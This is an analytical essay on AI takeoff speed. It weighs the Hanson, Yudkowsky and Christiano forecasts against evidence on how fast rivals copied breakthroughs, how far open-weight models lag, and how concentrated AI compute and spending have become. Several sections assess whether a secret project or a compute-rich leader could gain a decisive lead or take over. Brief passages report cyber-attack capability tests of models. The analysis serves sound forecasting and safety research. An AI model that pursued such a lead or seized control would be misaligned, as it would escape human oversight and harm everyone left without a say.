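Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, expects progress to be fast but continuous. In 2018 he proposed testing this by whether world output doubles over a full four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He called that outcome a slow takeoff, although the world economy has never doubled in as little as four years.

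Christiano's reasoning resembles Hanson's but relies less on intelligence having many parts. He argues that new inventions start small and that people invest more in improving them as they become more important, so large jumps become rare in important technologies. In a discussion with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Christiano said he expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes and nearly every other technology, while Yudkowsky expected it to develop like nuclear weapons. Christiano thought that even the ability of AI systems to improve AI without human help would grow gradually, so the feedback would strengthen over years.

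Yudkowsky replied that some abilities are worth little until they are complete. Having 95 per cent of the technology for a self-replicating organism does not bring 95 per cent of its impact. He expected AI to have little effect on world output until it could bypass the human economy. Christiano conceded that AlphaGo Zero was perhaps ten years ahead of the earlier trend in Go, but attributed this to how little anyone had invested in the game before.

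Later that year, Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to bet on any question where they disagreed. He complained that Yudkowsky kept calling events surprising on the gradual view without naming any in advance. Yudkowsky answered that they would both extrapolate straight lines in the near term, so their forecasts might hardly differ until shortly before the end.

They did find one disagreement. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano first said less than 4 per cent and later raised this to 8. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Longterm Wiki lists Yudkowsky's forecast as correct, which is generous because he had not called the event likely, but he deserves credit for giving it two to four times the probability that Christiano did. The result is weak evidence about economic continuity,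 since Christiano had said that a gold medal could come well before any massive economic impact.

The growth of AI companies fits his view better. He told Yudkowsky it would be crazy for someone to spend $1 billion and then earn $100 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue has grown extremely fast, but its spending on computing has grown with it. His test of world output remains open, because output has not doubled within a four-year period or a one-year period.

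### Which predictions of 2008 came true?

Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that events had supported his position over Hanson's. He said that simple methods had achieved so much in deep learning that the outcome was even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. A LessWrong reader disagreed, arguing that the success of deep learning contradicted both men in different ways.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post written about fifteen years after the debate, reviewed both men's predictions in detail and concluded that "Hanson probably does a little better", mainly because computing power had mattered so much. The author added that neither man had made many clear predictions, and that people who claim a great track record without citing clear predictions deserve little attention.

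Readers disputed the verdict in both directions. Some cited Hanson's support for Cyc, a hand-built store of common sense, while others cited Yudkowsky's confidence in clever algorithms. In one reader's thought experiment, researchers in 2008 would have got further with the papers on transformers but no modern chips than with the chips but no papers. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues count against this, since transformers offer only a modest advantage on small computers. But without the papers, the chips would also have achieved much less, because LSTMs use large amounts of compute inefficiently.

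| Prediction | Made by | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI projects would want Cyc's hand-entered knowledge | Hanson | Wrong |
| Broad ability requires people to build thousands of separate modules | Hanson | Wrong |
| AI needs a great mass of human knowledge | Hanson | Right for language models |
| Simple, general methods will replace specialised ones | Yudkowsky | Mostly right |
| Good algorithms matter far more than computing power | Yudkowsky | Wrong |
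| AI systems will struggle to share what they learn | Yudkowsky | Right about parameters, wrong about text and methods |
| A small group will build advanced AI, not a large industry | Yudkowsky | Wrong |

The reader who thought deep learning had contradicted both men was closest to the truth. Hanson was right that AI would need vast knowledge and resources, but wrong about how people would turn them into ability. Yudkowsky expected a simple method to produce many skills without a large industry behind it. The method did produce them, but it needed the industry. On the narrower question of a local takeoff, Hanson has been more accurate so far, because his predictions about resources bear more directly on whether a small project could win.

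That advantage is modest, because Yudkowsky also expected no takeover until AI passed a threshold, and neither man said in 2008 how to recognise that threshold before a system crossed it.

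## How quickly AI breakthroughs were copied

A large discovery gives its owner a lasting lead only if other developers take a long time to match it. Between 2012 and 2026, rivals took from two weeks to more than a year to match the best-known breakthroughs in deep learning. The lag depends partly on what counts as a match, because companies often announce that they have caught up based on a few favourable tests.

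Strictly defined, replication requires an independent group to reach the same score on the same test, under the same conditions, and to state what it spent. Google's December 2023 claim to have overtaken GPT-4 did not meet this standard. Google reported that its Gemini Ultra model had scored 90 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 86.4 per cent for GPT-4. But Gemini had worked through each question 32 times, while GPT-4 had answered once. When Gemini also answered once, it scored 83.7 per cent.

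After Anthropic showcased software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, the technology news site The Decoder reported that small open-weight models could spot some of the same flaws. Every model tested correctly flagged a piece of code from the FreeBSD operating system as vulnerable. But most still flagged it after programmers had repaired it, so they had not matched a model that can tell vulnerable code from repaired code.

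Leading companies have rarely published their costs since 2023, so few recent cases meet the whole definition. The table therefore counts a breakthrough as copied once another group has matched its score. It lists rival developers' models, which may be private, separately from open-weight models, which anyone with enough computers can run.

| Breakthrough | What its developer released | First match by another developer | First open-weight match |
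|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, autumn 2012 | Paper and code | New York University, 13 months | New York University, 14 months |
| Transformer, June 2017 | Paper and code | Salesforce, 5 months | Facebook, 12 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Detailed paper, paid access | AI21 Labs, 14 months | Meta, 23 months (approximate) |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Few details, paid access | Anthropic, 12 months | Meta, 16 months |
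| o1, September 2024 | Few details, paid access | DeepSeek, 4 months | DeepSeek, 4 months |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Paper and open weights | OpenAI already had o1 | Alibaba, 6 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Restricted access | OpenAI, 16 days (some tests) | None in tests up to July 2026 |

### What helped and hindered the copiers

AlexNet, an image-recognition network from the University of Toronto, won a 2012 competition with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University rebuilt it from the published description and came within 0.1 percentage points of its error rate. The original had trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, and the copy took 12 days on one. This is the cleanest replication in the table. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed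 to match AlexNet's performance fell 44-fold by 2019.

The transformer was also easy to copy, because Google's researchers published their code and had trained the model in three and a half days on only eight chips. Within five months, Salesforce researchers modified the design and got slightly better translations. A year after the original paper, Facebook's researchers matched the original model's accuracy with under five hours of training on eight chips.

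GPT-3 took longer to match, even though OpenAI described it in detail. The main obstacles were money and engineering. Meta trained its copy, OPT-175B, on 992 chips for about two months, and its engineers had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. OPT-175B did about as well as GPT-3 when the prompt contained no worked examples, but worse when it contained some. Meta gave the full model only to researchers who applied for it.

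OpenAI revealed very little about how it built GPT-4, yet Anthropic matched it sooner than anybody had matched GPT-3. By then ChatGPT had shown rivals how much money a good model could make. Two cases can't settle how much secrecy matters, but DeepSeek also demonstrated a model similar to o1 only ten weeks after its release, even though OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. OpenAI had, however, disclosed that trial-and-error training on long chains of reasoning worked, and had published graphs showing that more computation kept improving the results.

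In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which scored 79.8 per cent on a demanding mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 per cent for the full version of OpenAI's o1. The match was less clear on a wider range of tests. In Epoch AI's June 2026 data, DeepSeek's improved R1 from May 2025 scores 142.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and o1 scores 142.7, a difference well within the margin of error. DeepSeek may also have had help, because OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek trained on answers from OpenAI's models.

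R1 came with a paper and open weights, and within six weeks an Alibaba model nearly equalled its score on a mathematics competition, with 79.5 per cent. But the paper left out some details of DeepSeek's trial-and-error method. DeepSeek had reported that the method could bring a smaller model to 47 per cent on the same competition. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University reached only 30 per cent when they first tried it. They worked out several missing details and reached 50 per cent about two months after R1's release.

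The first copies used more training compute than the originals. According to Epoch AI's data, OPT-175B used about 1.4 times as much as GPT-3. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its match for GPT-4. That is about 1.8 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Later copies needed less compute than the originals. In December 2024 DeepSeek-V3 scored above GPT-4 on the Capabilities Index with about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. The early imitators presumably ran fewer failed experiments, because they knew from the start that the approach would work.

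### A seven-month jump with a two-week lead

Claude Mythos Preview was a large step in one field, cybersecurity. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and found the model around seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, reported that the model could exploit software flaws on its own, work that would take professionals days.

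On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited a source who said that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model. Sixteen days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI had estimated in February that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that both models "substantially exceeded" that pace.

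Nobody could have copied Mythos Preview in sixteen days, so the two companies must have been working in parallel. This is good evidence for Hanson's view that a lumpy advance need not be local. But finishing one simulation doesn't show that a model matches Mythos Preview at everything, and a newer version of Mythos later became the first model to complete all of AISI's simulated attacks. Both companies may also have had their models for some time before release, so the dates are weak evidence of who was ahead internally.

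Open-weight developers were much further behind. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 flaws in V8, a part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader, but The Decoder reports an average of about 76 per cent for the leading American models. On average, those models were able to run code of their own choosing through 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 could not do so through any.

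TechInformed notes that the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison and could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3. Neither point seems likely to explain a difference between 20 and none.

Anthropic has said it expects many other companies to develop models of this class within six to twelve months, according to SC Media UK. Some already claim to have done so, including the Chinese firm 360 Security Technology, whose founder called its Tulongfeng system "China's version of Mythos". In Semgrep's tests, GLM-5.2 beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 at detecting one common type of flaw, in which a website fails to check whether a user is allowed to see a record. Detecting such flaws is useful, but it is a much narrower task than what Mythos Preview can do.

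### How long a company stays ahead

Seven famous cases may not be typical. Epoch AI provides a continuous measure by tracking which model has the highest score on its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, until February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads was o1's, at 98 days.

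Companies stayed ahead for longer than their models did, because they often broke their own records. Only nine of the 17 records listed in the previous section moved the lead to a different company. Globaia counts 12 such changes over a longer period. Going by release dates, OpenAI held first place for about four-fifths of the time between February 2024 and June 2026, including three stretches of roughly six or seven months.

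Small margins decided some of these changes. GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points in Epoch's June data, but trailed it by 0.8 points after Epoch recalculated the scores for its September data. Counting changes at the top also doesn't show how close the runner-up was. A more useful measure for Hanson's argument is how long rivals took to match a score the leader had already reached. The table shows this delay for five OpenAI records, using Epoch's June scores.

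| OpenAI's record | Score | First rival to reach it | Rival's score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 (September data) | 98 days |
| o3, April 2025 | 147.1 | xAI's Grok 4 | 147.1 | 84 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | 103 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 154.7 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 56 days |
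| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 157.9 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.3 | 84 days |

The average lag is 85 days. At tenfold yearly growth, that would put the leader ahead by a factor of about 1.7. Three companies caught up in these five cases, so OpenAI had more than one rival to stay ahead of.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI also measured how far open-weight models trailed the leading models between January and May 2026. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. It rose to six months when they required the open-weight model to score higher than the earlier leading model, not just close enough that chance could explain the difference.

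The average difference in score was 8 points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the leaders needed about seven months to gain that much, so the stricter estimate is probably more accurate. An earlier Epoch study found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, which suggests the lag had grown slightly.

AISI found the opposite trend in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. It did worse on long attacks. One simulation involves 32 steps across a network of about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for eleven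 steps, then stalled and finished level with Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI is less confident in this result because it comes from only a few simulations.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker or competitor who waits a few months can therefore get much the same ability at a lower price.

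AISI warns that its measured lag of 4 to 7 months does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K3's result suggests that the warning was justified. A lag measured during steady progress may be of little use for predicting how quickly others will match the next sudden advance.

### What public tests miss

Developers can aim their training at well-known tests, which makes a follower look closer to the frontier than it is. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, is a possible example. It scored 146.1 on the Capabilities Index, about 7 points above DeepSeek-V3.1, a gap equal to half a year's progress at the frontier. In its own evaluation, CAISI found only a modest improvement over DeepSeek-V3.1 in every field it tested,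 including mathematics and programming.

A 2026 LessWrong post, *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible*, proposed using Mythos to check whether open models were really six to nine months behind or whether their scores overstated their ability. Kimi K3's results in July partly settled the question. It did fairly well overall for an open-weight model but failed the hardest part of the test. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the failure. A company that distills a rival's model can learn only from the answers the rival will sell, and Anthropic and OpenAI restrict what most customers can ask about attacking software.

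Tests with a maximum score can hide large differences in resources. In a simplified model that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving a system's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. By that estimate, a developer whose model scores 99 per cent on a test could have roughly 90 times the computing power of one whose model scores 98 per cent.

Lags measured from public models also leave out unreleased ones, which is one reason Epoch AI says its four-month estimate may be too low. In December 2025, AISI put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, but it also relied on outside data about published models.

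### How much of the lead comes from private methods

A rival can catch up quickly if the leader's advantage consists of published ideas, and less easily if it rests on secret techniques or enormous computing power. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these sources. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam that Google used. They then fitted the equation

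Y = β₀ + β · log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Y is the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(y/(1 − y)) for a score of y, and C is training compute. The period effect captures improvements that all developers share, and the developer effect captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better for the same compute. Mertens and colleagues estimated β at 0.79, so an effect of size d raises Y as much as multiplying compute by 10^(d/0.79).

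Shared progress over the whole period contributed a factor of 7.5. Microsoft's developer effect was a factor of about 60 compared with small developers, while DeepSeek's was only 2.3. OpenAI's was about 10, but the estimate is so uncertain that there may be no effect. Across all the models, differences between companies explained about 14 per cent of the variation in scores, and compute explained 32 per cent.

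Some of Microsoft's large advantage may come from distillation rather than a secret invention. The developer effect includes good training data and help from "teacher" models, and Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written. Companies also don't reliably repeat their own successes. Even after allowing for the company and the date, a model from one of the main developers at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

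Compute mattered most at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company methods 0.3, while GPT-4.5's own inefficiency subtracted 1.3.

That inefficiency suggests a problem with the data. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute GPT-4.5 used, so the study relies on an outside estimate. That estimate is about eight times Epoch's speculative figure for Grok 4, a later model. If the true amount were a tenth of the estimate, with all else equal, the contribution of scale would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, still three times that of shared progress. Mertens and colleagues also found scale dominant when they left out all the models with such estimates.

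The equation may still overstate the effect of scale. Keeping tens of thousands of chips working on a single training run takes expertise that companies don't publish, and Mertens and colleagues count the benefit of that expertise as part of the effect of compute. The equation also leaves out reasoning models, where methods seem to have mattered more. When the researchers added the ten reasoning models they had data for, the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress fell somewhat, though scale remained the largest factor.

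These results suggest that secret techniques alone would not keep a company far ahead. They also mean that a rival needs more than the leader's ideas to catch up.

### Who did the copying

In 2013 a university could match the best image-recognition system with one graphics chip. Since GPT-3, only large technology companies and firms with wealthy backers have matched frontier language models. The short lags support Hanson's claim that gains spread, but the gains went first to a handful of rivals. Their customers and the users of open-weight models could then use the same abilities, but few could have produced the next advance themselves. A merger, a government order or a chip shortage could remove enough rivals to lengthen the lag.

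These lags also come from a period when people did most of the research. If AI takes over that work, a twelve-week lag could give the leader a much larger advantage, and there is no evidence so far on whether rivals would also copy faster.

Each of these lags starts from a developer's announcement or release. OpenAI's rivals knew that o1 existed, could test it and had a reason to spend money on matching it. If a project kept both its system and its results secret, its rivals would have no such signal and might match it only by making the same discovery independently.

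## What concentrated computing power changes

A secret AI project would have far more to hide today than in 2008, when Yudkowsky pictured a small team with ordinary resources. That was still realistic in 2012, when AlexNet needed only two graphics chips. OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later, and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

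Training compute for the largest language models has grown four- to fivefold a year, though Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. In 2024 Meta used about 16,000 H100s for more than two months to train Llama 3.1 405B. At the same efficiency, 1.7 million H100s could do the same calculations in less than a day. However, OpenAI couldn't easily run all its chips as one machine, and it needs many of them to serve customers.

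Single sites have grown too. An Amazon campus in Indiana, where Anthropic does much of its computing, held the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, held about 550,000 across its two Colossus data centres in Memphis and plans to expand one of them to about 1.4 million. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity, roughly what two large nuclear reactors produce.

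### What the largest spenders plan

Four companies pay for much of this equipment. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) tracked how their 2026 capital spending plans changed over the year. The figures are in billions of dollars.

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
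| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The total is roughly three times what the four companies spent two years ago, and most of it goes to AI, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). It equals about 0.6 per cent of world output for the year, which the International Monetary Fund projects at $123.6 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. In the third quarter, the companies spent roughly every two weeks as much as the Manhattan Project cost in total, adjusted for inflation.

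Together with the software company Oracle, they generated $542.9 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026 but made capital investments of $556.9 billion. This was the first such shortfall since 2011, according to a Reuters analysis relayed in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026).

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about 25 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent, and their share had fallen. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. It is also based on the owner's nationality rather than where the chips are, and American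 companies often build data centres in other countries.

Many owners rent out their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. The next table therefore shows who used the chips. The shares assume a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, and the figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are little more than guesses about how much their parent companies give them.

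| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | just under 2 million | about 12% | Google |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | about 11% | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 6% or more | Amazon, Google |
| Meta's AI laboratory | about 1 million | about 6% | Meta |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | about 4% | xAI |

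Together, these five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, to recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements, and to AI for images, biology and robots. But OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, and Anthropic's probably grew faster than OpenAI's.

### What a hidden project would lack

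These figures support Hanson's view that a small project can't leap ahead by itself. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that the same five American companies accounted for around half of its sales of leading AI chips, by revenue, between 2023 and 2025. A newcomer has to compete with them for chips. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead to chips it designed itself, which took years to develop.

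The leading developers also depend on each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. It will pay xAI, a direct competitor, up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025. Microsoft lowered its spending plan for the year because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Chipmakers also help their customers borrow. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing Meta's plan to issue $95 billion in securities, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which repeats reporting by the *Financial Times*.

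Investors could also stop providing money. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of fund managers in a November Bank of America survey expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. A project with no product would find it even harder than these companies do to raise money on this scale.

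Chip smuggling gives a rough idea of how much hardware a project could gather without anyone noticing. By one estimate, smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Even if all of them were H100s and one project had them all, it would have had less than 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It could have repeated Llama 3.1's training in about two weeks, so it could have kept building models that trailed the frontier. To match OpenAI, however, it would have needed algorithms 17 times as efficient.

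Judging by the estimates of Gundlach and colleagues, a discovery as important as the transformer could supply a gain that large. The need for capital makes a hidden leap unlikely, but such a discovery could still make up for a project's shortage of chips if the project made it first and nobody else found it for long enough.

### The leaders no longer start small

The same concentration weakens the first premise of the case against a local takeoff, that the project begins with a tiny share of the world's resources. OpenAI has 11 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which would need to double only about three times relative to everyone else's to exceed their combined total. A project with a starting share of 1/100,000 would need 17 doublings, and a developer with 30 per cent would need just over one.

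AI computing power is a much smaller target than the world economy, since the world spends less than 1 per cent of its output on AI chips and data centres. But controlling it may be what matters, because if AI takes over most research, a company's chips also determine how many researchers it has. Hanson said in 2014 that his doubts about a local takeoff did not extend to a project that already owned a large share of the world's computers. Even if he is right about a project in a basement, his argument offers little reassurance about a company like Google.

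A calculation by Epoch AI makes this more plausible. It assumes that the two leading developers together use 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and that their supply quadruples each year while the world total triples. Their share would then reach 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent within five.

After that, the leaders could no longer grow by taking chips from other users. To keep quadrupling their supply, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI equipment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. The leaders could therefore have most of the world's AI computing power at about the time their growth slowed to the growth rate of chip production.

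Size brings a further advantage, because scale-dependent innovations such as the transformer help the largest developers most, even when everyone can read about them.

### Hanson's comparison with giant firms

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson compares fears of a few all-powerful AI systems with a prediction by Marx and Engels. They expected a monopolist to dominate each industry and these monopolists to merge into a few giant firms that would run everything. Many intellectuals found this plausible, but it did not happen. Hanson thinks people who worry about AI are repeating the mistake because they underestimate how hard it is to make a very large organisation efficient.

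His explanation comes from economists' research on whether a firm should make something itself or buy it. Making it is usually better when the work has to fit closely with the firm's main decisions, or when it is hard to write a contract specifying what a supplier must deliver. Otherwise the firm does better to buy from a specialist. Each task that firms can buy from each other gives them a reason to stay smaller, so an economy with many good contracts has no natural tendency to merge into one company.

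The AI industry fits this reasoning quite well. An hour of computing on a particular chip is easy to describe in a contract, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power. Google has more reason to design its own chips, since it can adapt them to the models it plans to train. What companies own and what they rent is still changing. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered investing in their own computing equipment, while xAI, which owns most of what it uses, has begun renting it out.

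However, the make-or-buy argument explains how many tasks one firm takes on, but not how many firms compete at a single task, which depends heavily on fixed costs. Airbus and Boeing make nearly all the world's large airliners, although each buys a huge number of parts from suppliers. The prediction about capitalism was wrong for the economy as a whole, but many industries have only two or three leaders.

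Training a frontier model is a fixed cost, because the developer pays it once however many customers the model serves. Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on frontier models, and half of that remains after the cost of running them. If staying at the frontier costs each developer $20 billion a year in research and training, the market can support five equal developers. If that cost quadruples every year while revenue only triples, the market can support only two after three years.

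Falling prices slow this process but don't reverse it. AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, and Meta told investors it expected its Muse model to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Savings like these let a newcomer build last year's model for much less, but a leader can spend them on a larger model. Prices can also rise, and in 2026 heavy demand raised the cost of renting an AI chip by about 30 per cent. New entrants who had to rent chips paid more, while companies that owned theirs avoided the increase.

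For now there are several leaders, and the table suggests that the one with the most computing power has only about three times as much as the fifth. Cloud companies help keep it that way. Amazon and Google both sell computing power to Anthropic and OpenAI, even though Google develops competing models. A company that sells chips or computing time earns more when several customers bid against each other.

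These partnerships are less reassuring if a cloud company comes to care more about beating its rivals than about rental income. If Google took back computing power it was renting to Anthropic, it would gain exactly as much as its rival lost. Contracts prevent this only while they last and courts can enforce them. Hanson's comparison therefore gives a good reason to expect a few large AI companies that depend on many others, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody could ever get far ahead.

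### Do smaller developers catch up?

Another argument supports Hanson's side even if the largest companies keep outspending everyone else. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that even companies that can scale their models exponentially faster than others will eventually have little advantage. A "meek" model is one built on a small, fixed budget. The argument depends on diminishing returns. Each further improvement takes more computing power than the last, so the leader gets less and less for its money while better chips and algorithms keep helping the follower.

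Suppose shared improvements make each dollar of training worth s times as much every year, and the leader also raises its spending by a factor of i every year. If both begin with compute C₀, then after t years the difference between their errors in predicting text is

gap = A·(sᵗ·C₀)^(−α) − A·((s·i)ᵗ·C₀)^(−α)

A and α are constants, and the errors exclude the part that no model can avoid. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap between them must eventually close. In the table, we assume that s is 3, i is 4, and halving the error takes 90 times as much compute. Both developers start with an error of 100.

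| Years | Follower's error | Leader's error | Gap | Follower's error divided by leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 68 | 16 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 71 | 47 | 25 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 51 | 22 | 29 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 18 | 2.2 | 16 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 0.05 | 3.3 | 72 |

In this example, the meek fall further behind for nearly four years before they start to catch up. The gap does not return to its first-year size until the tenth year. A contest that ended in the first few years would take place while the leader's advantage was growing.

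Some of the assumptions exaggerate the follower's disadvantage. If a leader's training budget began at $100 million and quadrupled every year, it would exceed $100 trillion after ten years, which is most of the world's annual output. The growth in its spending has to slow long before then. Fogelson and colleagues, in their 2026 revision of the argument, add that companies can keep scaling only while their revenue grows fast enough to justify it. Once the leader's spending levelled off, shared progress would keep narrowing the gap in error.

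Other assumptions favor the follower too much. The model treats every improvement in chips and algorithms as available to everyone. If the leader keeps some discoveries private, the follower improves more slowly. Fogelson and colleagues show that it still catches up in the long run, as long as shared progress does not stop completely. Innovations that work best at large scale have the same effect as faster growth in the leader's spending.

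Catching up also depends on what one measures. In the last two columns of the table, which describe the same two models, the gap vanishes while the ratio grows without limit. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a cheap smartphone can now beat the human world chess champion, so extra computing power no longer matters to anyone who only wants to defeat people. But the phone would still lose to a much stronger chess program.

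Fogelson and colleagues also describe contests in which only the ranking matters, such as a contract that goes to whichever model scores highest. Their framework doesn't cover these cases, because a leader can win the whole prize with a tiny advantage. A struggle for control between AI systems could work this way, though more likely a small advantage would only improve the leader's odds of winning.

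### A leader with 30 per cent of the world's compute

No company can devote 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power to research today. Google comes closest, with about 25 per cent of the total, but it says that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business. Suppose a leader did have 30 per cent and used all of it for research. Suppose also that its rivals have the other 70 per cent and share ideas with each other but not with the leader. The rivals still have customers to serve, so only part of their computing power goes to research, and some of their experiments duplicate each other.

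| Rivals' behaviour | Their useful research compute | Leader's 30 relative to that |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on research, no duplication | 49 | 0.6 times |
| 40% on research, no duplication | 28 | 1.1 times |
| 40% on research, a third of it duplicated | 19 | 1.6 times |
| 20% on research, a third of it duplicated | 9 | 3.2 times |
| Five equal rivals, 40% on research, no sharing | 5.6 each | 5.4 times |

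The leader does more research than all its rivals combined only if they use less than about 43 per cent of their computing power for research that isn't duplicated. How the rivals use their computing power matters as much as the leader's share of the total. Sharing research helps them a lot, because without it each of the five would compete alone against a leader with more than five times its research compute.

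Suppose the rivals in the third row triple their algorithmic efficiency in a year. If research speeds up in proportion to computing power, the leader ends the year with algorithms 1.9 times as efficient as theirs. If doubling the speed of research takes four times the computing power, the leader's algorithms are only 1.3 times as efficient. For the rivals in the fourth row, the corresponding figures are 11 and 2.4. The leader would do even better if it could read what its rivals share with each other, because it would have their results as well as its own.

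The leader could also train one very large model, using about 2.1 times as much computing power as any of its five equal rivals, which each have 14 per cent of the world's total. If efficiency and spending together advance twelvefold a year, as in the meek-models example, that advantage amounts to a lead of less than four months.

Customers who lost service would notice immediately, and so would rivals, who could respond by moving more of their own chips to research. That would shift them up the table within days if they were also willing to cut service to customers.

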